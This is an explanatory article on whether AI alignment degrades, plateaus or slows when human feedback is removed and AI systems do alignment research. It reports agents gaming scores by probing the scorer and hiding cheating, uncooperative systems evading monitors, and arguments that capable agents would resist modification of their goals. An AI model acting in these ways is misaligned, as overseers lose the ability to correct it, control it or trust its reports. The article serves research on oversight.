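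Reciprocation can also fail. AI lineages may invest in restoring themselves, and a growing AI population may leave too little human help for each system. Telling aligned systems from self-directed ones takes effort, and people who don't make that effort may benefit as much as those who do.

Some aligned behaviour may persist, but too little for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao drew hundreds of thousands of random parameter combinations and found that alignment met their condition for human survival in only 2.4% of them. With a reward worth 20% of normal resources, the share rose to 36.4%. They chose the parameter ranges for illustration, so the percentages are not forecasts.

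Selection can also be very slow. In simulations where people continued to favour aligned systems, the average share of aligned systems stayed at 87% or more during the first human generation after decoupling, although its long-run level was between 20% and 48%. Getting close to that level typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 300 to 1,100 years at two cycles a year. AI development will presumably change radically before then, so the faster declines above are more relevant to policy. Those declines happen only if helping puts a system at a large disadvantage in selection and people stop favouring systems that help.

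Lo and Zhao's model treats behaviour as an inherited probability, leaves out planning, and can't produce self-directed systems if none exist at the start. But it shows that people can still influence AI systems' behaviour after they stop giving training feedback, by choosing which systems to support.

### When the overseers are also AI systems

People's ability to choose well depends on detecting misbehaviour, which AI systems increasingly do. EleutherAI, an AI research group, models a race between cooperative AI labour, which helps find and fix misbehaviour, and uncooperative AI labour, which evades detection. Both kinds also help produce the next generation of AI and pass on their tendencies to it. EleutherAI's visual explainer adds a pool of human labour that starts large and becomes less important.

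The central equation closely resembles the earlier error model:

new uncooperative labour = (1 − x) × (leakage + r × existing uncooperative labour)

Leakage, the uncooperative behaviour that people and cooperative AI systems produce by accident, is about 6% of their work in the central case. The reproduction rate r is 1, so uncooperative labour reproduces as well as cooperative labour does. The fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed, x, starts at 28%.

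In EleutherAI's model, x falls from 28% to about 19% because uncooperative systems develop ways to evade monitors and, as these systems become more common, a smaller share of AI labour goes into building monitors. The uncooperative share rises from 5% to about 25% and settles there. If x stayed at 28%, the uncooperative share would settle at about 16%. With more pessimistic parameter values, oversight weakens until uncooperative labour takes over completely.

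EleutherAI treats an uncooperative share above 10% as high risk. When the team sampled the uncertain parameters at random, the share stayed below that threshold in 35% of the simulated worlds. In the central case, it passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour overtakes human labour in AI development.

Better human work alone doesn't change the outcome in the central case. EleutherAI tried lower leakage from human developers, better human monitoring and a lower initial uncooperative share, but the system always ended up in the same place. This result depends on the human workforce staying the same size while AI labour keeps growing. People can still change the outcome by deciding what AI labour works on. Tripling monitoring effort keeps the uncooperative share below 10%, and so does fixing known problems six times as fast. Even extremely fast fixing can't bring the share below about 8%, because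 developers can fix only the problems they have found.

These results depend on the very strong assumption that all of today's misbehaviour reproduces itself in later systems. EleutherAI says this is not true today but expects it to become more true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the uncooperative share ends up at around 1.5% instead of 25%. The value of r is also a guess, and below 0.7 the share stays under 10%. When EleutherAI let leakage and reproduction fluctuate over time, the proportion of safe worlds fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, because a temporary advantage for uncooperative systems can do permanent damage.

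Under this model, both outcomes are therefore plausible, and the gap between a stable error rate and collapse may be small because the systems that correct errors can acquire the same errors.

### Would a capable agent protect its values?

In all of these models, values change by accident or because of selection. A capable agent might see such changes coming and resist them. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-directed systems would have reasons to preserve themselves and their goals, and to acquire resources.

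Suppose an agent wants to cure as many patients as possible. It expects to cure 1,000 with its present goal, but only 900 if a modification makes it also care about profit. The present agent decides by counting cured patients, so it rejects the modification, even though the modified agent might be happy with 900.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt and others, 2016) shows that whether an agent keeps its goals when it can modify itself depends on how it evaluates the future. An agent that judges each future by the goals it will have at that time has a reason to adopt goals that are easy to satisfy. An agent that ignores the possibility of self-modification may change its goals by accident. An agent that correctly predicts the effects of a modification and judges them by its present goals has a reason to keep those goals.

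An AI system may also struggle to verify the successors it builds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied "tiling" agents, which build successors that share their goals and go on to build similar successors themselves. An agent that acts only on what it can prove would ideally prove that its successor's reasoning is sound. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic, prevents a consistent system from proving in general that its own proofs are reliable. In the simplest designs, each agent can therefore trust only a successor with a weaker proof system. Real AI systems don't work by formal proof, but they would still have to predict the behaviour of successors more capable than themselves.

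The agent also needs some control over its own modifications. Current language models generally lack this control, because their developers decide when to train them and on what. The models in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' loop could not refuse an update.

The agent may not notice gradual drift either. Clymer and colleagues imagine an agent that finds its attitude to democracy has changed and doesn't know why. If it judges the change by its new attitude, it may see nothing to correct. To protect its values, the agent needs a reliable record of what they were.

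If an agent meets all these conditions, its values could remain stable without human feedback, but it would protect flawed values as firmly as good ones. Suppose a system behaves badly in 5% of cases because its goals are slightly wrong, and human correction would have reduced that to 3%. By resisting modification, the system would keep the rate from rising to 6%, but it would also block developers' attempts to lower it to 3%.

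The corrigible systems in Christiano's basin argument are an exception, because they have a reason to preserve their openness to correction. With any other system, developers would have to correct the flaws before the system could protect those flaws from correction.

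## Alignment research done by AI

Someone has to find a system's flaws before it can protect people, and few people can do this work. In most of the cases so far, AI systems took over the rating and checking while people still invented the training methods. AI systems could invent the methods too. People would then be less directly involved in making the finished system, but alignment might improve faster because there would be many more researchers.

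In the error model, if people had been correcting 30% of the error in each round, AI researchers could exactly offset the loss of those corrections by lowering a and b by 30%. Lowering them by more than that would speed alignment up.

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, is one of the best-known supporters of this approach. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls that early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning lied and cheated on software tests, but he thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. If developers can make a system slightly short of superintelligence trustworthy, thousands of copies could do years of alignment research in a few months.

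In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets three conditions for success. People have to be able to evaluate the research, including work they can't test by experiment or check formally. They have to stop AI systems from secretly undermining it, or get good work even from systems inclined to do so. They also have to put in enough time, data, computing power and staff. Carlsmith thinks failure to meet each condition is plausible, but he wants people to try because making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work.

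AI companies may feel they have no alternative to handing safety work to AI. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that they have in effect admitted they will do so once AI can improve itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, says the companies fear humanity will otherwise get "left in the dust".

### Nine agents and one score

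Anthropic tested the idea in April 2026 on weak-to-strong supervision, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters as the student and one with half a billion as the teacher. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. As in Burns and colleagues' work, the score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered.

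Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed ideas, trained models, analysed the results, and shared findings and code. Burns and colleagues had usually recovered about 10% of the gap on a similar task.

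One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example. It combines this estimate with the student's prediction to correct the labels, trains the student on the corrected labels, and repeats with the improved student. People can follow this reasoning, and Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time checking the agents' solutions than inventing them would have taken.

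If the two people worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned existing methods instead of looking for new ones. But the agents' extra time is also the argument for automation, because an hour of an agent's work cost about $22 and a company can buy thousands of them.

People still chose the problem and how to score the results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the team picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, because it has a single objective measure of success. People also gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much of the gap as the people had. The agents did worse with a fixed workflow, because it stopped them from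 running small tests before committing to large ones.

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to other tasks, adjusting their settings but not their design. The better one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding results worse.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic describes this in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had recovered 78%, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that recovered 97%. They suspect that their way of drawing out what Sonnet knew was too simple, and add that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data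 they were developed on.

### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents also looked for shortcuts. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. In coding, agents that were supposed to judge programs ran them to see whether they worked.

Agents could also extract correct answers from the scoring system by changing their prediction for one test question at a time and checking whether the score rose. Some did this for the five predictions they were least sure of. Others trained the same method many times with different random starting values, kept the result that scored highest by chance, and built the next model on it.

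None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. The researchers detected and disqualified entries that relied on cheating. Limiting scoring requests helped only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten requests over hundreds of hours. Even the test questions from unfamiliar sources didn't reliably expose the shortcuts, because some shortcuts worked on those questions too.

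The agents could request scores as often as they liked, so they were in effect optimising against the test set. The 97% may therefore be too high even without deliberate cheating. The 94% on mathematics is better evidence that the best method works, because the agents hadn't developed the method on mathematics.

### Ten known failures

By then, AI agents had already worked on more familiar alignment problems. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger test covering ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

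For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research and proposed training methods for a small open model. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing the result, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the search continued for up to 48 hours. The agents weren't allowed to use benchmark questions, or training data from any stronger model. A method also failed if it measurably reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction-following.

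Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on. A method's score on a benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the original model and perfect performance. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when improvement is uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If it didn't improve one benchmark at all, its total would be zero. This makes it harder to gain by exploiting a weakness in one measure, as do the cautious combinations of reward models used against over-optimisation. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to others.

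The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison run with Petri, a tool in which an AI system holds difficult conversations to provoke misconduct.

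Agents working without people in each cycle therefore reduced alignment error on these measures. But the benchmarks contain earlier human judgements about what counts as deceptive or harmful, so the agents were optimising for feedback that people had already given. The study's original title on Anthropic's blog was broader: *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. "Well-characterized" is more accurate, because the method depends on someone having worked out how to measure the failure.

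### Did the agents need human ideas?

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and tested. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

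The people couldn't see their scores and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of so many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 percentage points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average.

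Anthropic's summary highlights deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals, while the agent figure uses only the best method from each run. Anthropic says Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller advantage than 85% versus 20%.

A second comparison is more useful for deciding whether removing people slows progress. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human-written idea to start from and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help either, although varied starting directions had helped in April. Perhaps the survey of earlier research that all the August agents read gave them enough to work with.

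This comparison included a control group, which many studies of closed loops lack, and showed no detectable slowdown. But it removed only the opening suggestion. People still chose which failures to work on and set the rules for success, and human researchers had written most of the earlier work the agents drew on. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers.

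Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement by taking 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asking Claude models what to do next. A Claude judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be a poor replacement for a good researcher, even if it can help one who is struggling.

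### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

In April, the agents developed their methods on small models, and the one method tried on a production model gave no clear benefit. In August, Chen and colleagues had an agent work directly on a large model. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a standard index of benchmark results. This version had some training on alignment-related examples, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

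Sonnet could create training examples but not invent new training procedures. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on alignment in the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This is some of the best evidence that a weaker AI system can help align a stronger one, but Sonnet selected its training examples with the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Anthropic had also trained the released model to handle many situations outside the ten failures, so equal scores would not have meant equal alignment. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The two models were also close in capability, so the result covers only one small step in a chain of successors.

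After the runs, the August researchers had another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 check the records, including the agents' written reasoning, for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the system that approved their plans. None of the methods the study reported as its best came from cheating.

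The low rate is somewhat reassuring, but the monitor and the agents were the same model, so they could have the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Both experiments used teams of agents, and Anthropic found in separate research that AI teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents.

Chen and colleagues expect something close to the slowdown view. They worry that alignment may progress more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get, but not that it will stop. An agent can run 96 half-hour experiments one after another in 48 hours. If a failure appears only after the model under test has worked continuously for two days, 96 such experiments would take more than six months. Running experiments in parallel would help, but the agent couldn't learn from one result before starting the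 next.

### Errors that reviewers don't notice

An agent can use a benchmark to check whether its method raised a score, but someone still has to decide whether the score is evidence about alignment in a more capable system. In April, for example, no test could establish whether supervising a 4-billion-parameter model with a smaller one resembles people supervising a superintelligence.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that such judgements could make automated research dangerous even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps to align its successor and to estimate the probability that the successor is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, developers release the successor, which then does the same for the next generation.

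They distinguish tasks with clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, from what they call fuzzy tasks. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down exactly how. Others are hard because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Deciding how far an honesty test on today's model applies to a much stronger one may be one of these.

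Training agents on human approval of such work teaches them to avoid the errors that people notice. The invented numbers below show what could happen to 100 flaws in a body of research. Half are obvious, and reviewers catch 90% of those but only 10% of the subtle ones. Training then removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

| | Before training on approval | After |
|---|---|---|
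| Obvious flaws | 50 | 5 |
| Subtle flaws | 50 | 45 |
| Flaws reviewers find | 50 | 9 |
| Flaws reviewers miss | 50 | 41 |

In this example, the number of flaws would halve, but reviewers would see it fall by 82% because the share they catch would drop from 50% to 18%. Alignment research would have improved, but people would have become much worse at telling how much is still wrong. The research would get worse only if training created new subtle flaws, for instance by rewarding agents for making weak results look strong.

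Greenblatt's experience suggests that something like this may already be happening. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he writes that AI systems seem to be getting better at making their work look good faster than at making it good, especially in areas that are hard to check. Agents often cheat on very difficult tasks without disclosing it. Later agents on the same project often fail to report the cheating too, partly because they believe the misleading write-ups. In the error model, such an error enters as b and persists through a. This is one researcher's account of working with these systems rather than a measured trend.

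Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why people might miss an AI system's errors. Agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. In their example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce so much work that reviewers rush, and research on superintelligence may eventually depend on arguments that people can't follow.

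Human researchers make systematic errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their errors, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.

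This argument is strongest for failures that stay hidden until they cause irreversible harm. It is much weaker for sycophancy, which users notice and developers can correct in the next release. Bowkis and colleagues also don't measure how many errors reviewers miss. The April experiment gives the argument some support, since its researchers failed to predict any of the agents' tricks. But they caught tricks once the agents used them, though on a task where they had the correct answers.

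### Ten reassuring papers

Even sound studies can mislead people who combine their results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. The combined evidence is strong if the papers are independent, but if they all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they could all be wrong together.

Suppose that before any studies, there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming. A study always gives a reassuring result if the agent is safe, and does so half the time if it is scheming. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that all the studies share a mistaken assumption that would make them reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. The table uses these numbers, which are also invented, to give the probability that the agent is scheming after a run of reassuring results.

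| Reassuring studies | If studies are independent | With a possible shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

After ten studies, someone who ignored the shared assumption would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 100. Another thousand studies of the same kind wouldn't bring the correct estimate below 9%, so one study that tested the assumption could be more informative than all of them.

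AI researchers may be especially prone to this problem if, like the voters in an amplification chain, they are copies of one model. The April agents drifted towards the same few ideas unless people sent them in different directions, and the August agents converged on one technique for sycophancy. Convergence did little harm when a separate benchmark could show whether the technique worked. It would matter much more if people believed a conclusion because many studies agreed on it.

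Training agents on easier tasks might help if the skill carries over to harder ones. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* argues that a habit of seeking the truth will generalise to harder tasks if agents start out mostly earnest about their work and stay that way. It accepts that agents could be very sycophantic by default. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can directly confirm such generalisation without already being able to judge the harder work. People would need either a theory that predicts how training generalises or a better way of checking.

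Amplification and debate could provide that checking by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of these would still be uncertain, and existing methods don't cover how to combine judgements that may be wrong for the same reason. They suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could examine closely.

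Chen and colleagues cite these arguments and restrict their claims to failures for which benchmarks or automated audits exist. The two groups therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. AI agents can speed up research where success is measurable, but developers could become overconfident if they treat rapid progress there as a sign that other problems are improving too.

### After the last human decision

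In both of Anthropic's experiments, people decided what to do with the results. If people stopped doing so, the AI system that took over alignment research would be the last thing they ever aligned, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026). Conitzer, an AI researcher who works on game theory, therefore thinks that fully automating alignment research is a contradiction in terms.

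He argues that once people are no longer involved, the initial system either is aligned with humanity or it isn't. The one possible exception he allows is a system that could simulate people faithfully, since consulting the simulations might amount to more human input. But nobody can build such a system now, and a less faithful simulation would rely on the system's learned model of people, which may be wrong in the same ways as the rest of the system.

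Conitzer may be right that everything depends on the initial system, but that doesn't mean its early flaws are permanent. In the error model, the starting error makes no difference in the long run if a stays below 1. The initial system has to reduce the flaws it passes on, including when it changes its own methods. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether it would, and Conitzer's argument doesn't settle the question.

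His argument does show how much developers would have to know before they stepped back. He points out that several new kinds of safety failure have appeared in leading models in the past two years, and he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated them. People could respond because they were still involved. A fully automated process might also notice new failures, but only if the initial system could recognise a problem that nobody had described to it.

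Keeping a person nominally in charge may not be enough. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system in familiar cases, developers could find it very hard to reject a much more capable system's argument that its successor is safe.

He thinks some automated alignment work is better than none if a company starts recursive self-improvement anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach. In October 2026 he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed. The group listed many, from better cybersecurity to a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems. He left with the impression that even enthusiasts for automated alignment research don't feel ready.

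### Could misalignment compound?

Anthropic is unsure whether fully self-improving models would solve alignment or whether rare misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors". Well-aligned models might be wise enough to stop development if they couldn't solve alignment. If misalignment compounded, it could become more frequent and harder to understand until people lost control.

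OpenAI also warned in a December 2025 blog post that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Sharing would let other researchers look for errors that one company's staff and models had missed, and it might reveal assumptions common to several safety studies.

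The outcome may also depend on how much work people do before they hand alignment research over to AI. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Greenblatt saying that the risk depends strongly on how hard people try. He has written that international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Leike says in the same article that a solvable problem still needs people to solve it. Their optimism is therefore little reason for a company to withdraw its researchers because alignment looks easy.

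Anthropic adds that people may be unable to build the tools that would show whether alignment is improving or getting worse. Suppose a model misbehaves in one case in 10,000. If the rate doubled with every generation, it would reach about one in ten after ten generations, and if it halved, it would fall to about one in ten million. But after one generation, a test of 10,000 cases would show no misbehaviour about 14% of the time if the rate had doubled, and about 61% of the time if it had halved.

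## Measurements that would separate degradation from slower progress

To find out whether misbehaviour is doubling or halving, researchers would have to train groups of models that differ only in how much human feedback they get, and follow them for many rounds rather than test one new model. Xu and colleagues varied the human share of feedback over five rounds, but used the same set of answers throughout. Most studies of self-distillation and self-improving agents had no group that kept receiving human feedback.

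### What each view predicts

| | Error in each round without people | Level after many rounds | When people return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation | Rises | Above the starting level | Falls, but people first have to undo the rise |
| Slowdown | Falls, more slowly with fewer people | The same for every group in the end | Falls faster, having only lost time |
| Plateau | Falls, then stops | Higher with fewer people | Falls below the previous limit |

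The direction of change can depend on the starting error, so researchers should start some runs with a low error rate and others with a high one. If both groups end up at the same error rate, the system has a plateau, whether the error rose or fell at first.

Bringing people back also shows how much progress was gained or lost in the rounds without them. In the earlier error model, suppose there is no new error (b = 0) and people normally correct 30% of the error in each round. If a = 0.9, ten rounds without people reduce an error of 5% to 1.7%, which would have taken about 2.3 rounds with people. If a = 1.1, the error rises to 13%, and people need about 3.6 rounds to bring it back to 5%. The error may also not fall when people return, as when fresh labels couldn't repair Wolf and colleagues' over-optimised models. That would be worse than rapid degradation that people can reverse.

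### Designing the experiment

Suppose every group starts with copies of the same model and trains on 10,000 comparisons of its own latest answers in each round. Depending on the group, people make 0%, 1%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the comparisons, chosen at random, and the current model makes the rest. The researchers run each group several times, for at least 20 rounds each time. They then restore full human feedback in half the runs, and later withdraw it again to see whether the error returns.

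Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, varied the share of harmful training data in this way. Kaplan trained two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, replacing between none and all of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. Every version got the same questions and the same amount of training. Even after training on only correct answers, one model, Qwen3.5-9B, refused 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests when it answered without reasoning first. Without this comparison group, a researcher could have attributed the whole decline to the harmful answers. In the proposed experiment, the group with 100% human labels would show what training does by itself.

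Equal computing power doesn't guarantee equal optimisation pressure, because a model in one group can move further from its starting point than a model in another. The researchers should save every version and compare those at the same KL divergence from the starting model. They should also compare versions with equal scores on capability tests, since a more capable model may make fewer mistakes for reasons unrelated to its values. But human feedback may affect capability, and matching on capability would hide that part of its effect, so the results should include both matched and unmatched comparisons.

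Another group would replace the human labels with equally accurate labels from an outside AI system. If this group does as well as the human-labeled group, the loop needed good information, and people were one way to supply it. If the human-labeled group does better, people contribute something besides accurate labels, perhaps by noticing new kinds of failure.

For a fair comparison, researchers would have to match the judges' accuracy on each kind of question as far as they can, not just on average, because consistent mistakes don't average out in training the way scattered ones tend to. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats AI feedback as biased whenever the AI system's probability of preferring one answer to another differs from people's.

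A separate panel of people would measure alignment error. The researchers must never use the panel's judgements to train the system, pick versions or decide when to stop. Pu and colleagues recommend withholding such results from the improvement process for the whole run and testing disposable copies of the agent, so that it can't remember the test. The panel would judge answers from all groups and rounds in random order, without knowing which group or round each answer came from. Its members would need much more time than ordinary labellers, because alignment error concerns what people would endorse on reflection.

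Even this panel could favour the models trained with human feedback, because it may overlook the same flaws as the labellers. The researchers could check for this by including tasks where they know the right answer but most people get it wrong.

Controlled comparisons like this are rare. Pu and colleagues cite a review that found 26 studies claiming to improve a system's method of improvement. Only four of them compared the earlier and later methods from identical starting points with equal budgets.

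### Why a few rounds aren't enough

The table gives invented error rates for a group with full human feedback and for three possible outcomes in a group with none.

| Round | With people | Without people: degradation | Without people: plateau | Without people: slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 6.4% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 8.1% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
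| 20 | 0.2% | 13.3% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| 40 | under 0.1% | 35.2% | 4.0% | 0.6% |

If the panel judges 1,000 answers from each version, an error rate near 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. After two rounds without human feedback, the error rate would be within that margin of its starting value whether the system was degrading, had plateaued or was improving more slowly. After ten rounds, the panel would probably detect degradation but could still confuse a plateau with slower progress. After 20, it could tell all three apart.

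More answers would help in a short study. To reliably distinguish 5.5% from 4.5% after two rounds, the panel would need to judge about 7,500 answers from each version. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model, and answers to several wordings of one question don't count as independent. But no number of answers from round two can show what happens in round 20, especially if the system has changed its own training procedure by then.

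### SAHOO's drift index

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) is perhaps the closest attempt so far to track alignment through repeated self-improvement. The study tested Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, divided equally among programming, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. In each of up to 20 cycles, the system evaluated the model's answer against a reference solution and used the result to write a prompt asking for a better answer. The model's parameters stayed the same.

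The researchers measured how far each answer had moved from the model's first answer with a Goal Drift Index:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × format + 0.29 × distribution

The first term compares numerical representations of the two answers' meanings, the second compares their words, and the third compares their layout. The last compares the overall spread of recent answers with the original spread. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 using 18 practice tasks on which people had labelled drift. They also checked whether answers obeyed explicit constraints, such as writing valid code or not making up facts. The process stopped if drift crossed the threshold or an answer broke every constraint.

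| | Programming | Mathematics | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality at the start | 0.672 | 0.689 | 0.678 |
| Quality at the end | 0.795 | 0.805 | 0.704 |
| Average drift | 0.320 | 0.330 | 0.354 |
| Broken constraints | 0 | 0 | 170 |

More than half of the broken constraints were fabrications. Quality rose by 18% in programming and 17% in mathematics, but by only 4% in truthfulness, where answers are harder to check.

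Sahoo and colleagues conclude that later improvements in quality come with a greater loss of alignment. They report that the ratio of quality gain to drift fell from nearly 1 to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third cycle, then levelled off. But their figures don't seem to follow from their formula. For truthfulness, the average gain divided by the average drift is about 0.07, while the reported ratio is 0.60. Averaging the ratios task by task would change the result, but such a large gap needs an explanation. They also give two different figures for the share of tasks that settled before the limit, 27.5% and 91.5%. Even a correct ratio would fall if the easy improvements came first and drift stayed the same, so a falling ratio doesn't necessarily mean that alignment is getting worse.

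The experiment can't distinguish degradation from slower progress, because the researchers neither varied the human share nor ran a group without safeguards, which they expect would have drifted much more. The reference solutions also gave the loop correct information in every cycle. SAHOO therefore shows that a model can revise its answers many times without setting off these particular alarms.

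### Is distance from the start misalignment?

The drift index rises when a model replaces a wrong answer with a right one. For example, replacing a single mistaken line with a full, correct explanation changes the meaning, vocabulary and format. Deleting "not" from a long warning about a medicine could kill someone, yet it would barely change the vocabulary or format and might change the measured meaning very little. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model is misaligned, the index measures distance from misaligned behaviour.

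Measurements inside a model have the same weakness. Kaplan used a published method that finds a direction in a model's internal activity associated with a trait such as power-seeking, then measures how far training moves the model along it. Training Qwen on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading, and harmful advice added a further shift about half as large. But the model trained on correct advice didn't behave in a more self-interested way. Comparing the two kinds of advice was necessary to identify which part of the change was harmful.

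Distance is still useful for deciding when to look more closely and for matching optimisation pressure between groups. People then have to judge whether the change was an improvement.

### How much comes from outside the loop?

The experiment also needs a better measure of feedback distance than the share of human labels. One proposal is to measure how much of each update comes from sources that the model's own history can't influence. If U is the update and V stands for those sources, the outside share is

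I(U; V) / H(U)

where H(U) is the information in the update and I(U; V) is the part of it that the outside sources account for. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero generated its own games, but the rules decided who won, so its outside share was high. A model that trains on its own unchecked text has an outside share near zero.

People are not always an outside source, because a model partly shapes their feedback if they see only the answers it selects or have picked up opinions from its output. A frozen AI judge trained on separate data could be more independent. The experiment's equal-accuracy AI group would have a human share of zero but a high outside share, so its results would show which measure better predicts alignment error.

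Independent feedback can still be wrong. Suppose each label is a choice between two answers, and the outside verdict is equally likely to favour either. Labels that match the verdict 90% of the time have an outside share of 53%, and labels that match it 75% of the time have 19%. But labels that contradict it 90% of the time have the same share as those that match it 90% of the time, because they carry just as much information about the verdict. Labels chosen by rolling dice would have an outside share of 100% if the dice counted as an outside source. The measure therefore has to include only sources that carry information about what people want, and researchers still have to check that training uses that information correctly.

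Calculating the outside share directly is impractical for an update to billions of parameters, but researchers could estimate a source's importance by replacing it with the model's own predictions and measuring how much the result worsens. They could also test whether the model learns to exploit its judge faster than it learns the task. The proposal is still untested, and different ways of estimating the outside share might rank the same training loops differently.

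### When the measure decays along with the system

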